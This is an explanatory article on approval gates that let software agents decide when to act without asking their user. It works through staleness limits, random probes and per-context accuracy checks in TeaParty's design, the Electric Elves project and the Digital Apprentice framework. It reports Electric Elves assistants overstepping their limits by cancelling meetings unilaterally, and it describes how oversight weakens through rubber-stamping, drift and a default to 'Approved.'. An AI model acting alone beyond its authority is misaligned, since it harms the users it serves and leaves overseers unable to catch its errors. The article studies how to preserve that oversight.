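# Safeguards for agents that learn from human corrections when to act alone: staleness limits, exploration rates and per-context accuracy checks

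## How an agent learns from corrections when to act without asking

Some software agents make decisions on behalf of one person. The agent proposes an answer, the person approves or changes it, and the agent stores the outcome to help predict what that person would decide next time. As its predictions improve, the agent makes more decisions without asking. This approach belongs to the wider field of adjustable autonomy. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes agents in this field as varying their own autonomy and handing control of key decisions to others, typically their human users.

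A person has reason to let the agent act without asking only while it still predicts their decisions well, and its predictions can become wrong when they change their mind. Designers have proposed three safeguards: limiting how old the person's last answer may be, sending the person a random share of the decisions the agent is confident about, and recording the agent's accuracy separately for each kind of decision. *Human Proxy*, the design page for an agent that stands in for its user among teams of other agents, combines all three. It lists the agent's accuracy on real decisions as unmeasured.

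### The learning loop

Suppose Ruth runs a software project in which other programs must write a plan before they do any work, such as changing a web page or moving a database. Every plan used to wait for Ruth. Now an assistant reads each plan first and predicts her answer, such as "approve", together with a stated confidence, which is the assistant's own reported probability of being right. A component called an approval gate then either lets the assistant's answer stand or escalates the decision, which means sending it to Ruth.

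When Ruth answers, the assistant gains a label, which is a recorded human answer to compare with the agent's prediction. If her answer changes or rejects the assistant's proposal, the label is also a correction. For example, she might reject a plan that the assistant proposed to approve, or send it back with a step added. The gate files each label under a context, a category with its own record, such as "final review of database moves" or "first draft of a web page".

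*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) described an early and unusually transparent way to predict what a user would do. Its assistants, which handled email and meeting calendars, stored each situation they observed along with the action the user took. In a new situation, an assistant found the few most similar ones in memory (five, for example) and predicted the action with the best support among them. Its confidence was higher when those examples closely matched the new situation and agreed with each other. The agent in *Human Proxy* predicts twice, once from memory before it reads the plan and once afterwards. A large shift between the two predictions suggests that something in the plan mattered, and the agent keeps that to learn from.

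An assistant is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Neither method guarantees this. Suppose the assistant states 90% confidence on 100 plans and Ruth answers all of them. If about 90 of her answers match, the assistant is calibrated at that level. If only 60 match, it is overconfident, and the gate is using a confidence figure that is too high.

An assistant can be well calibrated on average but overconfident on one kind of task. Suppose 80 of those 100 plans are web-page changes, of which the assistant gets 78 right, and the other 20 are database moves, of which it gets 12 right. The total is 90, which matches its stated confidence, yet it is wrong on 40% of database moves. Confidence can even be highest where the assistant has the least experience. Chernova and Veloso (2014), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, point out that when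 training examples form a ring around an empty region, many classifiers are most confident in the middle of that region.

### What a wrong approval costs

The gate can make two kinds of mistake. A false approval is a decision the agent let through that the human would have rejected or corrected. A needless escalation is a question whose answer the agent had already predicted correctly. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's answer is wrong, *F* the cost of a false approval and *I* the cost of interrupting Ruth. Acting alone costs *p* × *F* on average, and asking costs *I* whatever she replies. The assistant should therefore act when

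*p* × *F* < *I*, which is the same as *p* < *I* / *F*.

If a false approval is three times as bad as a question, the assistant should act only when the probability of error is below one third. At a calibrated confidence of 90%, the expected harm of acting is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 interruptions, compared with 1 for asking, so the assistant acts. The overconfident assistant also reports 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. Its expected harm from acting is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 interruptions, so it should ask, but its gate still computes 0.3 and lets the plan through.

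If a false approval is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary question, the permitted error rate falls to 1%. Acting alone at a calibrated confidence of 90%, which was ample before, now carries an expected harm equal to ten interruptions. The harder problem is showing that an assistant meets the new limit. An assistant that is wrong 3% of the time exceeds the limit threefold, yet it has about a 54% chance of getting 20 answers in a row right. A record of 20 correct answers can therefore support autonomy at the lower stakes, but it is very little evidence for autonomy at the higher stakes.

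*Human-AI Collaboration, Adjustable Autonomy, and the Proxy Agent*, an essay from the same project as *Human Proxy*, argues that a false approval is worse than a needless question because the person may not discover it until it has done damage, while a question takes a moment of attention. The essay treats this asymmetry as a structural property of the decision rule and rejects tuning it by hand. The argument is persuasive that false approvals are worse, but it doesn't establish the ratio between the two harms. *Human Proxy* gives corrections three times the weight of approvals when it tracks the agent's record, but this is a bookkeeping choice, not a measurement of how much mistakes harm its user. Maes and Kozierok let the user set two confidence thresholds for each action, a "tell-me" level at which the agent offered a suggestion and a higher "do-it" level at which it acted. Users could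 demand more confidence for actions that were harder to reverse. The same reasoning applies to Ruth, who can restore a web page in a minute but may never recover a lost database.

The cost rule is a special case of a rule from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the program may take the next step. Horvitz's example, LookOut, read incoming e-mail, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar. Each option's expected value is a straight-line function of that probability, so the best choice changes where the lines cross. One crossing separates doing nothing from asking, and a second separates asking from acting. With Ruth's figures (a penalty of 1 for a question, 3 for a wrong approval and 0 for a right one), the second crossing is at a two-thirds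 chance of being right.

Horvitz stressed that the thresholds depend on circumstances. When a user is deep in other work, an unwanted calendar window does more harm, so LookOut should need a higher probability before acting. At an approval gate, the threshold for acting falls when the user is busy, because asking interrupts the user. If Ruth is so busy that an interruption does her twice as much harm, while a false approval does the same harm as before, the rule allows an error rate of up to two thirds. She then sees the fewest plans in the weeks when she is least able to notice what the agent did without asking.

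The rule makes two simplifications that matter later. It treats Ruth's answers as prompt and correct, although overloaded reviewers may approve actions without checking them carefully. It also counts the burden of asking a question but ignores the value of the label the agent gets back.

### Why success removes the evidence

The rule needs an estimate of *p*, which comes from labels. In the first month, Ruth answers all 50 database plans, and the assistant correctly predicts 47 of her answers, or 94%. The gate starts letting these plans through. In the second month, it passes 48 of 50 plans and escalates the other two to Ruth. Of the 52 labels now on record, 50 are a month old. The two new ones come from plans the assistant was unsure about, so they provide almost no information about the 48 on which it was confident.

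Then a database move goes wrong, and Ruth decides that no such plan may start without a rollback step, a way to undo the change. This is preference drift, a change over time in what the same person would decide in the same situation. The assistant keeps approving plans without the step because the first month's labels support doing so. Each of these is a false approval, but none enters the record, which stays near 94%. The assistant stopped asking Ruth once it predicted her decisions well, so it no longer gets the answers that would show whether it still does.

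A gate that counted silence as agreement would do worse. It would count 48 unreviewed approvals as matches, so the match rate would be at least 95 in 100 and would keep rising for as long as Ruth saw none of the approvals.

*Human Proxy* names two failures that follow, "rubber-stamp" and "drift". A rubber-stamping agent approves everything. If Ruth approves 95 plans in 100, the agent matches her 95% of the time but misses every plan she would have stopped. The cost rule may not catch this. At a cost ratio of three, the agent's expected cost is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 interruptions per plan, well below the one interruption a question causes, so the rule lets it continue. At a ratio of 100, the expected cost is five interruptions, and the rule stops it from acting alone. An overall match rate is therefore a poor test when most answers are approvals. Counting false approvals among the plans Ruth rejected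 reveals the problem, even with old labels.

An agent that has drifted follows an outdated picture of the person. Sorting Ruth's old labels more finely won't reveal the change, because each label was correct when she gave it, so only a new answer from her can reveal it.

Deleting old examples only partly solves this problem. Maes and Kozierok's agent deleted its oldest example once its memory reached a maximum size, partly so that it could follow the user's changing habits. But it added an example only after the user had approved the action. When an agent automates an action and the user doesn't respond, it adds no new example and so doesn't delete an old one.

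### From levels of automation to learned autonomy

Researchers were studying how much to delegate to machines before there were learning agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators control remote undersea vehicles at different degrees of automation. According to *Human-AI Collaboration, Adjustable Autonomy, and the Proxy Agent*, Sheridan's later work set out ten levels from full manual control to full autonomy. As the level rises, the operator gives up carrying out the action, then choosing among options, then the decision itself, and finally any say in whether the machine reports what it did. In that tradition a designer fixes the level, whereas adjustable autonomy lets it change while the system runs.

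An early attempt to learn from users when an agent should act without asking went badly. In the Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California, which Scerri and colleagues describe, each researcher had a software assistant called Friday that rescheduled meetings and volunteered its user for presentations. Friday asked its user what to do in each case and whether to handle such cases alone in future. From the replies it learned two decision trees (branching sets of rules), one for the action and one for whether to act without asking. At first, when the second tree's result was to ask, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on its own.

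One Friday agent then cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from its training examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced a choice. A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. An uncertainty threshold would not have stopped the first error, because the agent was confident. The second agent had correctly identified a decision it should not make, but made it anyway because its gate treated silence as permission. Scerri and colleagues replaced the decision trees with a planning method that weighs the harm from errors against the harm from delay and can allow more time for a decision, for instance by postponing a meeting. They report that it made sensible choices over several months of daily use.

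Chernova and Veloso's Confidence-Based Autonomy is closer to the loop at Ruth's gate, and they tested it in a controlled comparison. A learner imitates a human teacher and stops for a demonstration when a state is unfamiliar or ambiguous. A state is unfamiliar if its distance from the nearest demonstrated example is more than three times the average distance between neighbouring examples. It is ambiguous if similar past examples point to different actions. For ambiguity, the method sets each confidence threshold at the average confidence of the held-out examples that the classifier got wrong. Some of those errors normally have above-average confidence, so the learner will still make some confident errors. In the second half of the method, the teacher watches the learner act alone and, after a mistake, supplies the action it should have taken.

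Chernova and Veloso compared five ways of choosing what the teacher demonstrates, using a simulated car on a busy highway. The car travelled at a fixed 60 miles an hour among slower traffic and could only keep its lane or move one lane left or right. For each method, they measured the share of time the trained car spent in contact with another vehicle.

| How the learner got its demonstrations | Demonstrations | Time in collision, final test |
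|---|---|---|
| Teacher chose them in advance | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Learner asked, one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Learner asked, several adjustable thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher corrected mistakes only | 547 | 0% |
| Learner asked and teacher corrected | 703 | 0% |

Asking when unsure was efficient but didn't prevent every error. The learner with adjustable thresholds stopped asking altogether while it still clipped other cars, and only the two methods with corrections eliminated the last collisions. In the combined method, the learner's requests produced 83% of all demonstrations, but corrections made up 73% of the final 100. The remaining errors were mostly ones the learner would never have asked about. Asking still reduced collisions during training, from 278 for the learner that relied on corrections alone to 188 for the combined method.

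The experiment was small. One person, an author, did all the teaching, in a single simulated task, and the experiment did not test a change in the teacher's preferences. The teacher also watched every action the learner took alone, which does not happen with an approval gate. For the runs that relied only on corrections, the authors slowed the simulation from five frames a second to two so that the teacher could keep up. Ruth cannot watch her assistant that closely without giving up the time it was supposed to save her.

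The three guards provide part of what a teacher watching the agent would. A staleness guard forces escalation when the last label in a context is older than a set limit, so the agent does not rely indefinitely on an answer the person may no longer stand by. An exploration rate sets the share of decisions that the agent escalates at random even though the gate would have let them through. This produces labels on confident decisions, and a decision escalated only for this reason is called a probe. An accuracy check withholds autonomy in any context where the agent's predictions have matched the human's answers too rarely. For example, an assistant with a poor record in database moves cannot make them without asking, however confident it is.

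## The guards that published designs specify

*Human Proxy*, the design page that combines all three guards, is part of the documentation for TeaParty, an open-source research platform where teams of AI agents carry out projects for a person. A companion page, *Approval Gate and Human Proxy*, gives the gate's rules in enough detail to trace a single decision. The thresholds are exact, but none is based on a measurement of how well the agent predicts its user.

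### How TeaParty's gate reaches a decision

A TeaParty project needs approval at three points: its statement of purpose, its plan and the finished work. Each combination of approval point and task type is one context.

The agent predicts the user's response twice, before and after reading a plan. The first prediction draws on a list of the user's habits, a log of similar decisions and a store of memories. The second takes account of the plan and the first prediction. Each time, the agent writes what the user would say in ordinary prose and ends with a confidence between 0 and 1. The gate uses the second prediction. The agent records the cause of a shift only if the two confidence figures differ by more than 0.3. According to TeaParty's *ACT-R Memory Model for the Human Proxy*, the program sets confidence to 0 when it can't find a figure in the agent's output, so the decision normally goes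 to the user.

The gate then runs five checks in order, each of which can only lower the agent's confidence:

- **Memory depth.** The gate counts how many different contexts the memory store covers and caps confidence if there are too few. The minimum used to be 3 and is now 0, so this check never fires.
- **Contradiction.** The gate caps confidence if the retrieved memories contain a conflict that the agent cannot resolve alone, such as two similar plans that the user answered differently. Simple rules sort the conflicts, and a language model judges the unclear ones.
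- **Staleness.** The gate caps confidence if the context's record is more than 7 days old.
- **Exploration.** The gate caps confidence at random on 15% of decisions.
- **Accuracy.** Once a context has at least 10 interactions, the gate caps confidence if the agent's predictions after reading the plan matched fewer than 85% of the user's answers.

In pseudocode, with *c* as the agent's stated confidence after reading the plan:

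```
if contexts in memory < 0:                           c = min(c, 0.5)
if memories hold an unresolved contradiction:        c = min(c, 0.5)
if the context's record is over 7 days old:          c = min(c, 0.5)
if random number between 0 and 1 < 0.15:             c = min(c, 0.5)
if interactions >= 10 and accuracy < 0.85:           c = min(c, 0.5)

if mode is "always":       ask the user
else if c >= 0.8:          the agent's answer stands
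else if mode is "never":   the agent's answer stands,
                           or "Approved." if it is empty
else:                      ask the user
```

The documentation gives 0.5 as the cap for every check except accuracy. It gives no figure for accuracy, so the 0.5 used in the pseudocode is an assumption. Any cap below 0.8 has the same effect. In the default mode, a single failed check sends the decision to the user, and the order of the checks doesn't change the result.

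Suppose a plan for a database move reaches Ruth's gate. From memory alone, the agent predicts with a confidence of 0.55 that she will approve. It then reads the plan, finds a rollback step, and raises its confidence to 0.91. Because its confidence shifted by 0.36, the agent stores a note that the rollback step made the difference. None of its memories conflict. Ruth last answered a question in this context five days ago. The random number is 0.62, so this plan is not a probe. The agent has matched 11 of her 12 answers here, or 92%. Nothing lowers the 0.91, so the agent approves the plan without showing it to Ruth.

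If Ruth had last answered eight days ago, the gate would have cut the 0.91 to 0.5 and sent her the plan. It would have done the same if the random number had been 0.10, or if the agent had matched only 10 of her 12 answers (83%). Her reply would then have added a label to the context, restarted the seven-day clock and updated the accuracy record.

The cost rule gives 0.8 as the right threshold for a calibrated agent if a false approval is five times as bad as a question, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. The same threshold applies whether Ruth's agent is changing a web page or moving a database. A project can set a gate to ask always, ask when unsure or never ask, but the documentation describes no way to require more confidence for decisions that are harder to undo.

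### Where the thresholds came from

TeaParty's *Research Provenance* traces the gate's mechanisms to earlier research. It describes an older version that used a running average of the user's approvals in each context to decide whether the agent could act alone. The agent always had to ask when a context had fewer than 5 observations. The current design keeps the older version's staleness and exploration rules.

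The exploration rate comes from research on bandit problems, in which a gambler must discover which of several slot machines pays best while losing as little as possible on the others. One simple strategy is to play the machine that has paid best so far most of the time and pick a machine at random with a small fixed probability. TeaParty keeps this probability at 15% instead of letting it shrink over time, because a user's preferences can change at any point. The comparison is loose because a gambler learns something from every play, whereas Ruth's gate learns her view only when it prompts her.

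The staleness guard draws on research into concept drift, which studies prediction problems whose right answers change over time. *Research Provenance* cites ADWIN, a method published by Bifet and Gavaldà in 2007 that compares recent data with older data and drops the older data when the two averages diverge. TeaParty uses a seven-day clock and no statistical test. The clock can't detect whether Ruth has changed her mind, but it guarantees that the gate prompts her occasionally. ADWIN could not replace the clock because it needs recent labels, and a gate that has stopped prompting her has none.

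The rule requiring at least 5 observations came from recommender systems, which can't reliably score a new film or product that few people have rated. *Research Provenance* notes that the recommender literature typically uses minimums of 10 to 20. The designers chose the 5 observations, the 7 days, the 15% and the weighting in the running average themselves, and *Research Provenance* concludes that these values do not appear to come from any specific paper.

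The accuracy rule is newer, and the documentation gives no source for either the 85% or the 10 interactions. The gate page does cite an 85% result, from a study in which Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and tested how well the agents reproduced those people's survey answers. TeaParty's designers use that result as a reason for having the agent consult records of past conversations, and they state that it is not a performance target. The documentation does not connect the result to the accuracy threshold, and answering surveys is a different task from judging plans.

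The running average is now used only for monitoring. Each approval moves it 30% of the way towards 1, and each correction counts as three such steps towards 0. One correction takes an average of 0.90 down to 0.31, and it then takes four approvals in a row to bring it back above 0.8. One correction could therefore suspend the agent's autonomy for some time under the older gate. The current gate doesn't use this average to decide, though corrections still enter the memory store and the accuracy record.

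The designers based the average on a model of trust that Lee and Moray developed in the early 1990s using a simulated pasteurisation plant. The model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in operators' choices about using the automatic controllers. This is good evidence about when people hand over control, but it doesn't show that they do so at the right time, which is what the designer of an approval gate needs to know.

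TeaParty's designers stopped using the average of approvals as a gate mainly because a high value let plans through unread. The average also doesn't measure how well an assistant predicts a person's decisions. If the agents that write Ruth's plans get worse, she will reject more of them and the average will fall, even if her assistant predicts every rejection. The current accuracy check counts a correctly predicted rejection as a success. TeaParty now uses the old average to detect when the plans themselves have got worse.

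### Gaps in the specification

In a new context, almost none of the gate's checks test the agent. The memory minimum is 0, there are no earlier answers to contradict each other, and the accuracy check doesn't start until the tenth interaction. There is also no last label, and the documentation doesn't specify whether the gate treats a missing date as stale. If the gate doesn't treat it as stale and the agent states a confidence of at least 0.8, only the exploration rate can send the decision to Ruth. An overconfident agent would then have an 85% chance of approving her first database move without her.

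The memory minimum used to prevent this by capping confidence until the memory store covered three different contexts. As a result, the gate at first sent every decision in a new project to the user. TeaParty's developers say this constant escalation forced people to rubber-stamp decisions, so they set the minimum to 0. They also judged that better prompts had made the agent's stated confidence trustworthy enough to settle clear-cut cases from the start.

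The concern about rubber-stamping is reasonable because approval without reading isn't evidence of what the person would have decided after reading, yet the gate may still count it as confirmation. TeaParty's home page describes rubber-stamped approvals as a sign that the agent's model of the user was right. But the developers don't report how often people approved without reading, and they have no measurement to support their trust in the agent's stated confidence.

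Requiring a few labels in each context was an alternative to removing the minimum. The old rule measured how varied the agent's experience was and ignored how much it had in the context at hand, so thirty answers about one kind of plan would have failed, but one answer at each of three gates would have passed. A per-context minimum would have covered Ruth's first database moves without holding up web pages the agent already knew well. Bernstein's *Empirical confidence from outcome history*, from another open-source project, comes closer to this by recording outcomes for each type of agent and decision and requiring a minimum sample before relying on them. It also treats self-rated confidence as uncorrelated with correctness, the opposite of TeaParty's judgement. Settling that disagreement would take measurements on the agent and task in question.

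The accuracy check might rarely apply. TeaParty's notes on its memory system give an estimate of perhaps 50 to 200 gate interactions over the system's lifetime. Three gates and five types of task make 15 contexts, so giving each context ten interactions would take 150 in total, even if they were spread evenly.

Once the check is active, an agent that approves every plan will still pass it wherever the user approves at least 85% of plans. TeaParty's designers saw their agent approve too readily at the gate for the project's purpose, so they added an instruction there to ask one specific question before approving anything. The other two gates have no such instruction.

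The staleness rule has an ambiguity that could disable it. *Human Proxy* describes the limit as seven days without human feedback, but the gate page measures it from the last update to the accuracy record. The two are equivalent only if the agent's unreviewed decisions never update that record. If they did, a busy context would never reach the limit, no matter how long ago Ruth last saw a plan.

Even with the date recorded correctly, a limit in days fits some patterns of work badly. During a busy week, the agent could settle a hundred plans on the strength of a label that is six days old. If Ruth took a quiet fortnight off, the next plan in every context would go to her, although the agent had done nothing in the meantime. The memory store avoids this by counting interactions instead of days, but it can forget quickly. It scores each memory as

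*B* = ln(Σ *t*ᵢ^−0.5),

where each *t*ᵢ is the number of interactions since the agent stored or used the memory. The agent retrieves only memories that score above −0.5. A memory that it has stored but never used scores −0.35 after two interactions and −0.55 after three. By this formula, Ruth's rejection of a plan without a rollback step would become unavailable at the third interaction unless the agent had used the memory by then. The list of her habits and the log of past decisions might still preserve the lesson, and the designers acknowledge that the −0.5 needs calibration.

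"Never" mode removes the protection because the agent's answer stands at any confidence. A failed check changes nothing, and the user supplies no labels. If the agent returns no text, the gate returns "Approved.", so a software fault becomes a false approval whenever the user would have objected. This conflicts with the project's own standards. According to the gate page, an empty reply in its transcripts is a timeout, not a silent approval, and according to TeaParty's contributor guide, developers should treat silent fallbacks as errors because they hide failures. An empty answer should stop the work, even when the user has asked for no interruptions.

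No gate uses "never" mode by default, but TeaParty's *Key Takeaways* describes a session run without escalation, in which the agent handled every sub-team gate alone. It gave specific, useful revision notes on some of the work but repeatedly deflected questions at the gates for individual tasks. The developers concluded that it needed to handle empty input better.

The documentation is also unclear about whether the checks run in the current software. According to the gate page, every guard except the memory minimum still runs. The memory model page, however, describes the function that applies the guards as "currently a passthrough", meaning it returns the agent's confidence unchanged. That phrase may refer to the whole function or only to the memory minimum, which is mentioned in the same sentence. Settling the question would require reading the code, which is in a public repository.

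Automated tests don't resolve it either. The contributors' guide describes approval-gate decisions as too unpredictable to test automatically. That is true of the language model's predictions, but the caps are simple arithmetic on dates and counts. A test could supply a fixed confidence of 0.95 and an eight-day-old label, then check that the gate requests the user's approval.

TeaParty's *Proxy & ACT-R Memory*, an account of a session from about May 2026, suggests that the agent's own judgement had replaced fixed thresholds. During work on a joke book, the agent received six questions and chose each time whether to answer alone or consult the user. It consulted the user on five. On the other, it read the project's files and its own memories, then rejected the statement of purpose. The account mentions no numerical confidence, staleness date or random draw. The agent made only one decision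 alone, and it was a rejection, so the session provides no evidence about false approvals.

### The experiments TeaParty has planned

TeaParty's developers have designed seven experiments and built the software to run them. As of May 2026, TeaParty's *Experimental Results* listed all seven as not yet run, and no later results appear to have come out. Two of them concern the agent that stands in for the user, but neither would show what the staleness guard, the exploration rate or the accuracy check contributes.

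TeaParty's *Proxy Convergence* proposes a study in which one person works through 50 tasks with the same agent. The designers expect the gate's escalation rate to settle at 20% to 35% of decisions and its false-approval rate to stay below 5%. They expect the person to spend 50% to 70% less time on approvals than at the start. Afterwards, the person would review everything the agent had approved alone. This review is the best part of the design because it would expose false approvals that the gate never records.

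However, fifty tasks are too few to confirm the 5% limit in one context. Even if the agent made no false approvals in 50 decisions, a true rate of almost 6% would be consistent with the result at 95% confidence. The study also compares the older gate's ways of estimating confidence. The designers want a field in which the person's preferences are fairly stable, so that learning is easier to measure, but this would give the guards against drift little to detect.

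The other study, TeaParty's *Asymmetric Regret Calibration*, concerns the threefold weight on corrections, which its designers openly call a guess. They plan to try weights of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 on 30 tasks each, using the first ten tasks as a warm-up. They expect the best weight to lie between 2 and 5. Their proposed score is

total regret = (false approvals × weight) + needless escalations.

This formula scores the results using the weight being tested, so a gate that gives little weight to false approvals would receive only a small penalty for making them. The table below shows the effect using the designers' own forecasts, treating them as counts per 100 decisions and taking 4 for their range of 3 to 5 and 1 for "less than 1".

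| Weight | False approvals expected | Needless escalations expected | Score as planned | Score if a false approval always costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 55 |
| 3 | 4 | 25 | 37 | 37 |
| 10 | 1 | 60 | 70 | 63 |

Under the planned score, a weight of 1 scores best despite having the most false approvals. With a fixed penalty of 3, a weight of 3 scores best, but only because the calculation assumes the ratio the designers were guessing at. Better evidence would come from how much mistakes harm a real user, for example by comparing the hours Ruth spends restoring a database with the minutes she spends reading a plan. Even a well-designed version would first have to make the weight affect the gate again.

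### Promotion by formula in the Digital Apprentice

TeaParty's gate determines for each plan whether the agent may act. In *The Digital Apprentice*, published in June 2026 for the company Pheo, Weber and Taneja propose giving an agent a standing level of authority for each skill and specify when that level may change. The agent can never raise its own level.

The agent begins by observing how a professional works. Once a person authorises it to produce drafts, a supervisor reviews each draft. At the next level, the agent prepares work for real use, but a person must approve each piece before it has any outside effect. At the highest level, the agent works alone under continuous monitoring, and a person intervenes only in exceptional cases.

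After the initial authorisation, promotion depends on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a batch that needed a human correction. Writing ρₜ for the rate in the latest batch, an agent moves up a level only if

- ρₜ < ρₜ₋₃, so the rate is lower than it was three batches earlier;
- ρₜ ≤ τ, where τ is the highest correction rate that the organisation will accept;
- a large enough share of the batch reaches a set quality score, if a validated scoring method exists; and
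- a person records their authorisation.

Suppose Ruth's agent drafts plans in batches of 20, and she corrects 6 in the first batch, then 4, 3 and 1 in the next three. Its correction rate has fallen from 30% to 5%. If she accepts a rate of up to 10% and has no scoring method, the agent qualifies for promotion, but she still has to authorise the promotion. TeaParty has no authorisation step, so its agent gains autonomy as soon as its confidence and record are good enough.

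Promotion requires the correction rate to fall, so an agent that Ruth never corrects can't be promoted. A fall is also weak evidence of learning when batches are small. If an agent's true correction rate stays at 10%, a batch of 20 will still show fewer corrections than an earlier batch about 39% of the time. The ceiling on the correction rate does more to protect the user, but Weber and Taneja give no value for it or for the batch size.

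Weber and Taneja also recognise that a low correction rate may mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They recommend monitoring the reviewer's engagement and running periodic seeded checks, in which someone plants test cases among the ordinary work. The promotion formula includes neither safeguard, so an agent with an inattentive reviewer could still meet every numerical condition.

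Demotion needs no human approval. The system withdraws a level of autonomy when the correction rate exceeds a set limit, or when the agent is too uncertain because the work differs from what it has seen before. To regain the level, the agent must meet the promotion conditions again and receive a new authorisation. It is sensible to make demotion easier than promotion, because a late demotion allows errors to continue, while a needless one gives the user some extra reviewing.

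The correction-rate trigger is weakest at the highest level, where Ruth no longer sees routine plans and so can't correct them. The framework has no limit on the age of her last answer and no random probes, so it relies on automatic quality scores to detect deterioration. Those scores could remain high if Ruth began to require rollback steps but the scoring rules did not. Weber and Taneja list a change in the person's methods as one possible cause of drift and would respond with more observation, but the system would first have to detect the change.

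Their pilot tested other parts of the system. A Qwen language model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each part, and a Gemma model scored the answers on six qualities, including style, grounding in the source material and whether they gave a clear next step. The system averaged 0.717 out of 1 when it could only search the professional's documents. Choosing the best of several answers raised this to 0.780, and combining different answers raised it to 0.803. After an onboarding process turned the documents into explicit guidance on the professional's methods and style, the score reached 0.957.

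Weber and Taneja then moved the requests to a new topic. The average fell only to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear next step fell the most, to 0.770. Switching to a method that combined different answers raised that score to 0.905 and brought the average back to 0.957. The pilot illustrates why a system should track each quality separately, since a large drop in one may barely change the average. But the pilot used a single collection of documents, and Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals or significance tests. A model assigned the scores before any human had checked the answers.

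The pilot did not test the promotion rule, because no agent gained or lost authority and the results did not depend on anyone's correction rate. It also provides no evidence on preference drift, because the change in topic altered what people asked for, not what the professional would have accepted.

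## Worked calculations of how staleness, exploration and accuracy checks interact

No published test shows how TeaParty's three guards behave together, so the examples below use elementary probability to estimate it. They use TeaParty's settings: a 7-day staleness limit, an exploration rate *e* of 0.15, and an accuracy threshold of 0.85 that applies once a context has 10 labels. Plans arrive at random in each context, at an average of *r* a day. Unless otherwise stated, the assistant is always confident enough to act, and only a guard can stop it. Ruth answers every question promptly and correctly, which makes the guards look better than they would with a tired reviewer. Only her answers restart the 7-day clock.

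### How often each guard produces a label

After Ruth answers a question, her next one in that context comes from a probe if there is one within seven days. Otherwise it comes from the first plan to arrive after the limit. Probes occur at an average rate of *er* a day, so the chance of getting none in seven days is

*Q* = exp(−7*er*).

The stretch before a probe or the seven-day limit, whichever comes first, lasts (1 − *Q*)/(*er*) days on average. Plans arrive at *r* a day, so that stretch contains (1 − *Q*)/*e* of them, including the probe if there is one. With probability *Q* there is no probe, and the next plan goes to Ruth because the context is stale. That adds one more plan, giving

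decisions per label = (1 − *Q*)/*e* + *Q*.

The share of plans that Ruth sees is one divided by this number.

| Plans in the context | Chance of no probe in 7 days | Share escalated, staleness guard alone | Share escalated, both guards | Average days between labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 a day | 0.5% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 1.3 |
| 1 a day | 35% | 12.5% | 21.4% | 4.7 |
| 1 every 5 days | 81% | 41.7% | 48.2% | 10.4 |
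| 1 every 20 days | 95% | 74.1% | 77.5% | 25.8 |

In a busy context, nearly all the labels come from probes, while in a quiet one most come from the staleness guard. With exploration alone, Ruth would see 15% of plans in every context, but where a plan arrives only once every five days, she would wait an average of 33 days between labels. The average gap in the table can exceed seven days because the staleness guard can't produce a label until a plan arrives, but no plan goes through without Ruth during that extra wait.

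The exploration rate therefore mainly affects Ruth's workload in busy contexts, and the staleness limit mainly affects it in quiet ones. Halving the exploration rate to 7.5% reduces escalations from 15% to 8% in a busy context with five plans a day, but only from 48% to 45% in a quiet one with a plan every five days. Doubling the staleness limit to 14 days reduces escalations from 48% to 34% in the quiet context and leaves them at 15% in the busy one.

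In a context with fewer than about two plans a week, the two guards alone would keep the escalation rate above 40%, however well the assistant predicted Ruth's answers. TeaParty's designers expect a rate of 20% to 35% in their convergence study, so the study's result will depend partly on how fast the participant works through the tasks.

The formula also ignores the fact that real work comes in bursts. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, simulated kinds of case that each made up about 8% of a stream but arrived in clusters. In the simulation, 57.6% of 60-case windows contained none of a given kind, compared with fewer than 1% if the cases had arrived independently. Suppose Ruth's database moves arrive in a batch of seven one afternoon every other week. The staleness guard sends her the first, and there is a 38% chance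 (0.85⁶) that the other six all go through without her.

### What ten labels can support

With 10 labels, the assistant needs at least 9 matches to pass the accuracy check, since 8 would be only 80%. If its true accuracy is 70%, its chance of passing is

10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ = 0.149,

or about 15%. An assistant with a true accuracy of 95% has a 9% chance of getting 8 or fewer right and failing.

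The unlucky assistant recovers quickly, because every plan in a failed context goes to Ruth. If it had 8 matches in 10, four more in a row would bring it to 12 in 14, or 86%, and restore its autonomy. The lucky assistant takes longer to catch. If it passed with 9 in 10, a miss on any of its next three labels would suspend it, but in a busy context collecting those labels takes about 20 decisions. It makes 17 of them alone and, at 70% accuracy, gets about five wrong. The gate also recalculates after every label, so an assistant with 70% accuracy has about a 23% chance of passing at least once by its 30th label.

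Even a perfect record of ten is weak evidence. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive a limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. The same method works for an assistant with no misses. If its true error rate is π, the chance of *n* correct predictions in a row is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence:

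π = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For ten labels, this is 26%. An assistant that matches all ten could therefore have a true accuracy of 74%, well below the threshold it passed.

Solving for *n* gives the number of labels needed to support a given accuracy. Supporting 85% accuracy takes 19 labels with no misses, or 30 with one miss. Ruth would need 99% accuracy if a false approval were 100 times as harmful as a question, and supporting that takes 299 labels with no misses. At five plans a day and a 15% exploration rate, collecting 299 labels would take about 2,000 decisions over 13 months, and her preferences would have to stay the same throughout.

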